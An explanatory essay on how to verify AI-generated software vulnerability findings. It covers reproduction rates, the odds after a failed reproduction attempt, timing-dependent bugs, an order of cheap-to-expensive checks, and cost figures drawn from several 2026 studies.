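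If the proof of a bug still triggers it after a fix, the fix may be bad. *ARVO* (2026) describes a project that reran crash reports from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source programs with large numbers of generated inputs. The project found patches that OSS-Fuzz had wrongly listed as fixes. One vulnerability stayed open for about two years while its public entry called it fixed and included the input that triggered it. The project also identified 1,519 false reports, where the recorded input didn't cause the expected crash even in the archived copy of the program.

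### When the defect doesn't appear

Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, describe a system that writes an exploit for each finding that has survived a model's attempt to refute it. It runs the exploit in an isolated container for up to two minutes. Of 190 findings, it confirmed 144. Another 24 runs were inconclusive and 8 ended in errors, so 32 findings got no real answer. Only 13 counted as not reproduced, and one as blocked. (The procedure has no run on a corrected version, so some of the 144 may be weaker than they look.)

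Discarding all 46 unconfirmed findings would have removed a much larger share of the findings about some kinds of defect than about others. OpenAnt confirmed 16 of 18 findings about access to files outside the intended folder, but only 2 of 6 about attacks that exhaust a server's resources.

Attempts to reproduce known vulnerabilities often fail even though the defect is real. *NICE* (2026) reports that an automated system reproduced 60 of 110, and that 34 attempts ran into a 90-minute limit. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025), human participants could not reproduce 32 of 150 sampled vulnerabilities, in 22 cases because they couldn't set up the environment. Some of these needed closed-source software, and others needed a version that was no longer available. A team checking its own current code should have less trouble setting up the environment.

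How much a failed attempt says depends on how often attempts succeed for true findings. If *a* is the share of true findings that the system reproduces, and *b* is the share of false findings for which it produces a convincing but wrong proof, then

odds after a failed attempt = odds before × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*)

In the 100-finding example, the verifier kept 36 true findings and 18 false ones. Suppose *a* is 0.55, about the rate in *NICE*, and *b* is 0.05.

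| | True | False | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept after reading | 36 | 18 | 67% | 72% |
| Reproduced | 19.8 | 0.9 | 96% | 40% |
| Not reproduced | 16.2 | 17.1 | 49% | |

A team that discards every finding it can't reproduce gets a very accurate list, but its recall falls from 72% to 40%, and nearly half of the discarded findings are real. If *a* were 0.95, as it might be for a division by zero in a short function, only about one in ten unreproduced findings would be real, so discarding them would be much more reasonable.

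*a* is particularly low for defects that depend on timing. In a *race condition*, two parts of a program run at the same time and the result depends on which is faster, so the defect may appear only occasionally. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes running each proof ten times for this reason. If a race condition shows up in 5% of runs, ten runs miss it 60% of the time, and it takes about 59 runs to reduce that to 5%.

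Running the code is not enough to confirm a design flaw, because the program may do exactly what its author intended. If the web shop allows unlimited password guesses, a test can send ten thousand and show that none are blocked, but it can't determine whether the design should limit them.

A written standard can't be run. When Agarwal's agents looked for errors in the C++ standard, they compared how several compilers treated 587 small test programs. A disagreement between compilers suggests a mistake in a compiler or in the standard, but somebody has to read the standard to find out which. In one case, several agents confirmed a defect that was actually a deliberate decision, documented only in the list of changes between two versions of a proposal.

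Failed attempts therefore need their own label. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) describes a system that lists the unresolved conditions in its report when it can't run a proof. Cloudflare's agents record what they lack on a "wishlist", with enough detail for the system to repeat the task once a person has supplied the missing tool. The list had received 25,472 entries by June 2026, including a request for a FreeBSD machine to finish a proof. Cloudflare also has its "needs repro" class, so its rule about fake findings is less strict in practice than it sounds.

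Software can also lose a finding by treating its own failure as a negative result. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examined 12 open-source security scanners. Three of them treated a badly formatted or cut-off answer from the model as "no vulnerability". Another, raptor, downgraded any finding supported only by the model. A finding whose test never compiled can be lost in the same way if the pipeline records only "confirmed" and "not confirmed".

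### An order of checks

Since a person's time is the most expensive, a sensible pipeline starts with cheap checks and leaves as little as possible for the end.

1. **Mechanical checks.** Ordinary code confirms that the cited file exists, that the quoted line is in it and that any test or patch parses. This costs almost nothing. As in *PROBE*, a wrong line number calls for a correction rather than a rejection.
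2. **Reading.** A model looks for a guard or a false premise, and drops the finding only if it can cite the line that refutes it.
3. **Execution.** The pipeline runs a test on the original and the corrected code, and records which lines it reached. It should do this in an isolated container, since both the code and the exploit may do damage.
4. **A person.** The reader gets the confirmed findings with their tests, and a separate list of unreproduced ones with the reason for each failure.

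*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) used a similar order to compare 24 combinations of models and agent programs on one company's code. Each model first rechecked its own findings in a separate session. A model from another family then reviewed the remaining findings against the source code. The last step was a proof of concept, where feasible.

Their results suggest that quick checks can discard too many true findings. The models explicitly rejected 1,232 of their own reports, and later review classed 680 of these as true. Many of the 680 were duplicates of reports that the same model had kept. Counting each defect once per model, the models kept 3,979 confirmed defects and lost 455, or about 10%. The exact share is uncertain because models also made most of the later judgements. Still, it seems wise to test doubtful findings by running the code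 instead of dropping them after a quick reading.

Galea Curmi and Wilde record findings with a blocked proof separately, but still count them in the "false-report rate". A model that finds real defects in hard-to-run code will therefore look less precise than it is.

Running code can cost less than reading it. In *OpenAnt*, agents that read through the code to work out what an attacker could reach accounted for 73% of the $1,461 total cost. In *NICE*, an attempted reproduction took about an hour but cost 73 cents on average, slightly less than the panel's verdict on one finding in *PROBE*. For a short function in a project whose tests already run, execution can come straight after the mechanical checks. Agarwal put the compulsory test after two rounds of reading, but running the test first would have been quicker for a claim like the OpenSSL one.

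Once a test exists, a maintainer can run it and check whether its expected result is correct, instead of tracing the code to find out what it does. If the expected result is correct, the team can keep the test after fixing the defect, and it will fail again if the defect returns.
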